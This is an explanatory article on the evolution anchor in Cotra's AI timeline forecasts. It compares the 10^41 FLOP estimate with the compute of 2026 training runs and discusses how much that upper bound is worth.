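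Shulman and Bostrom think a realistic world is probably unnecessary. AI programs have already learned from simple games and abstract mathematics, and an artificial environment could test reasoning more directly than a forest does. Testing an animal's abilities might also take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. Using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed for simulation, but they would have to operate at ordinary speed, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years to repeat.

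Cotra also considered reasons why 10^41 might be too low. The cells that came before true neurons may have done useful computation, and in animals with very few neurons, simulating the effects of DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Cotra left the estimate centered on 10^41 partly to allow for these possibilities, despite expecting that engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways.

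### Training a network is not a rerun of evolution

The most important objection is that AI companies don't search the way evolution does. Mutations are random, and natural selection acts on them only through how many offspring their carriers leave, so an animal's whole life provides very little information about any one gene. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how each of the network's adjustable numbers contributed to an error and then changes them all slightly to reduce it. A large network may have hundreds of billions of these numbers, and training may adjust them many thousands of times.

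*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* argues that AI researchers should invest more in artificial evolution because evolution has been running about a billion times as long as an individual learns. It acknowledges, however, that one could call evolution's computation "dumb" and an individual's learning "smart". To save computation, it suggests starting from a digital equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms, which are simple enough to specify, rather than from the origin of life.

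Cotra used AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, to argue that gradient descent is far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP, which the animals in Cotra's estimate would have performed in a hundredth of a second. If training needed as much computation as evolution to produce the same level of ability, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

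### Training runs in late 2026

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable models in the world, used under 10^26 operations in training. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text. A commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models. The largest known training run in data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations.

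At 10^25 FLOPS, 10^26 operations correspond to ten seconds of evolution. Cotra's figure, 10^41 FLOP, is 10^15 times as large. Current AI chips perform a few trillion operations per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would use as much energy as humanity now consumes in tens of millions of years. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth could somehow continue, it would take about 20 years to get from the computation used to train Grok 4 to 10^41 FLOP.

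A single training run is not quite comparable to evolution's whole search, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies spend heavily on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. If the final run used only 1% of the total compute, the total would be 10^28 FLOP, still far below the anchor.

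The models also learned from text that people wrote, and those people's brains did computation too. At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived performed about 10^35 FLOP. That is a millionth of Cotra's total of 10^41, so adding it to the computation used in training would still leave the sum well short of her figure. But evolution built the brains that produced the text, so the small amount of computation used to train the models shows little about how much engineers would have needed to produce human intelligence without any examples.

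### What remains of the upper limit

This is all consistent with the anchor as an upper limit, since 10^26 is less than 10^41, but it makes the limit nearly useless for forecasting systems like today's. Language models can already write, program and prove theorems after training on a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. It would be surprising if giving them the human abilities they still lack took 10^15 times as much. Counting origins changes the estimate by a factor of about four, which is too small to matter beside a gap that large.

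A fixed number of operations is also a poor measure of what AGI needs, because training methods keep improving. Cotra estimated only what the methods of 2020 would need, and expected later methods to need less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress and thinks training computation alone is not enough to judge a model's capabilities.

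Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends such estimates as a way to set limits on when AI might arrive. The evolution anchor can still set a limit for someone who believes that networks trained on human text will stall and that engineers will have to evolve intelligence from scratch. Convergence gives that person a reason not to multiply 10^41 FLOP by a vast number to account for planets where intelligence never evolved, at least for intelligence up to the level of crows. But 10^41 FLOP is so far beyond present computers that, even as a reliable limit, it would not show that AGI is close.
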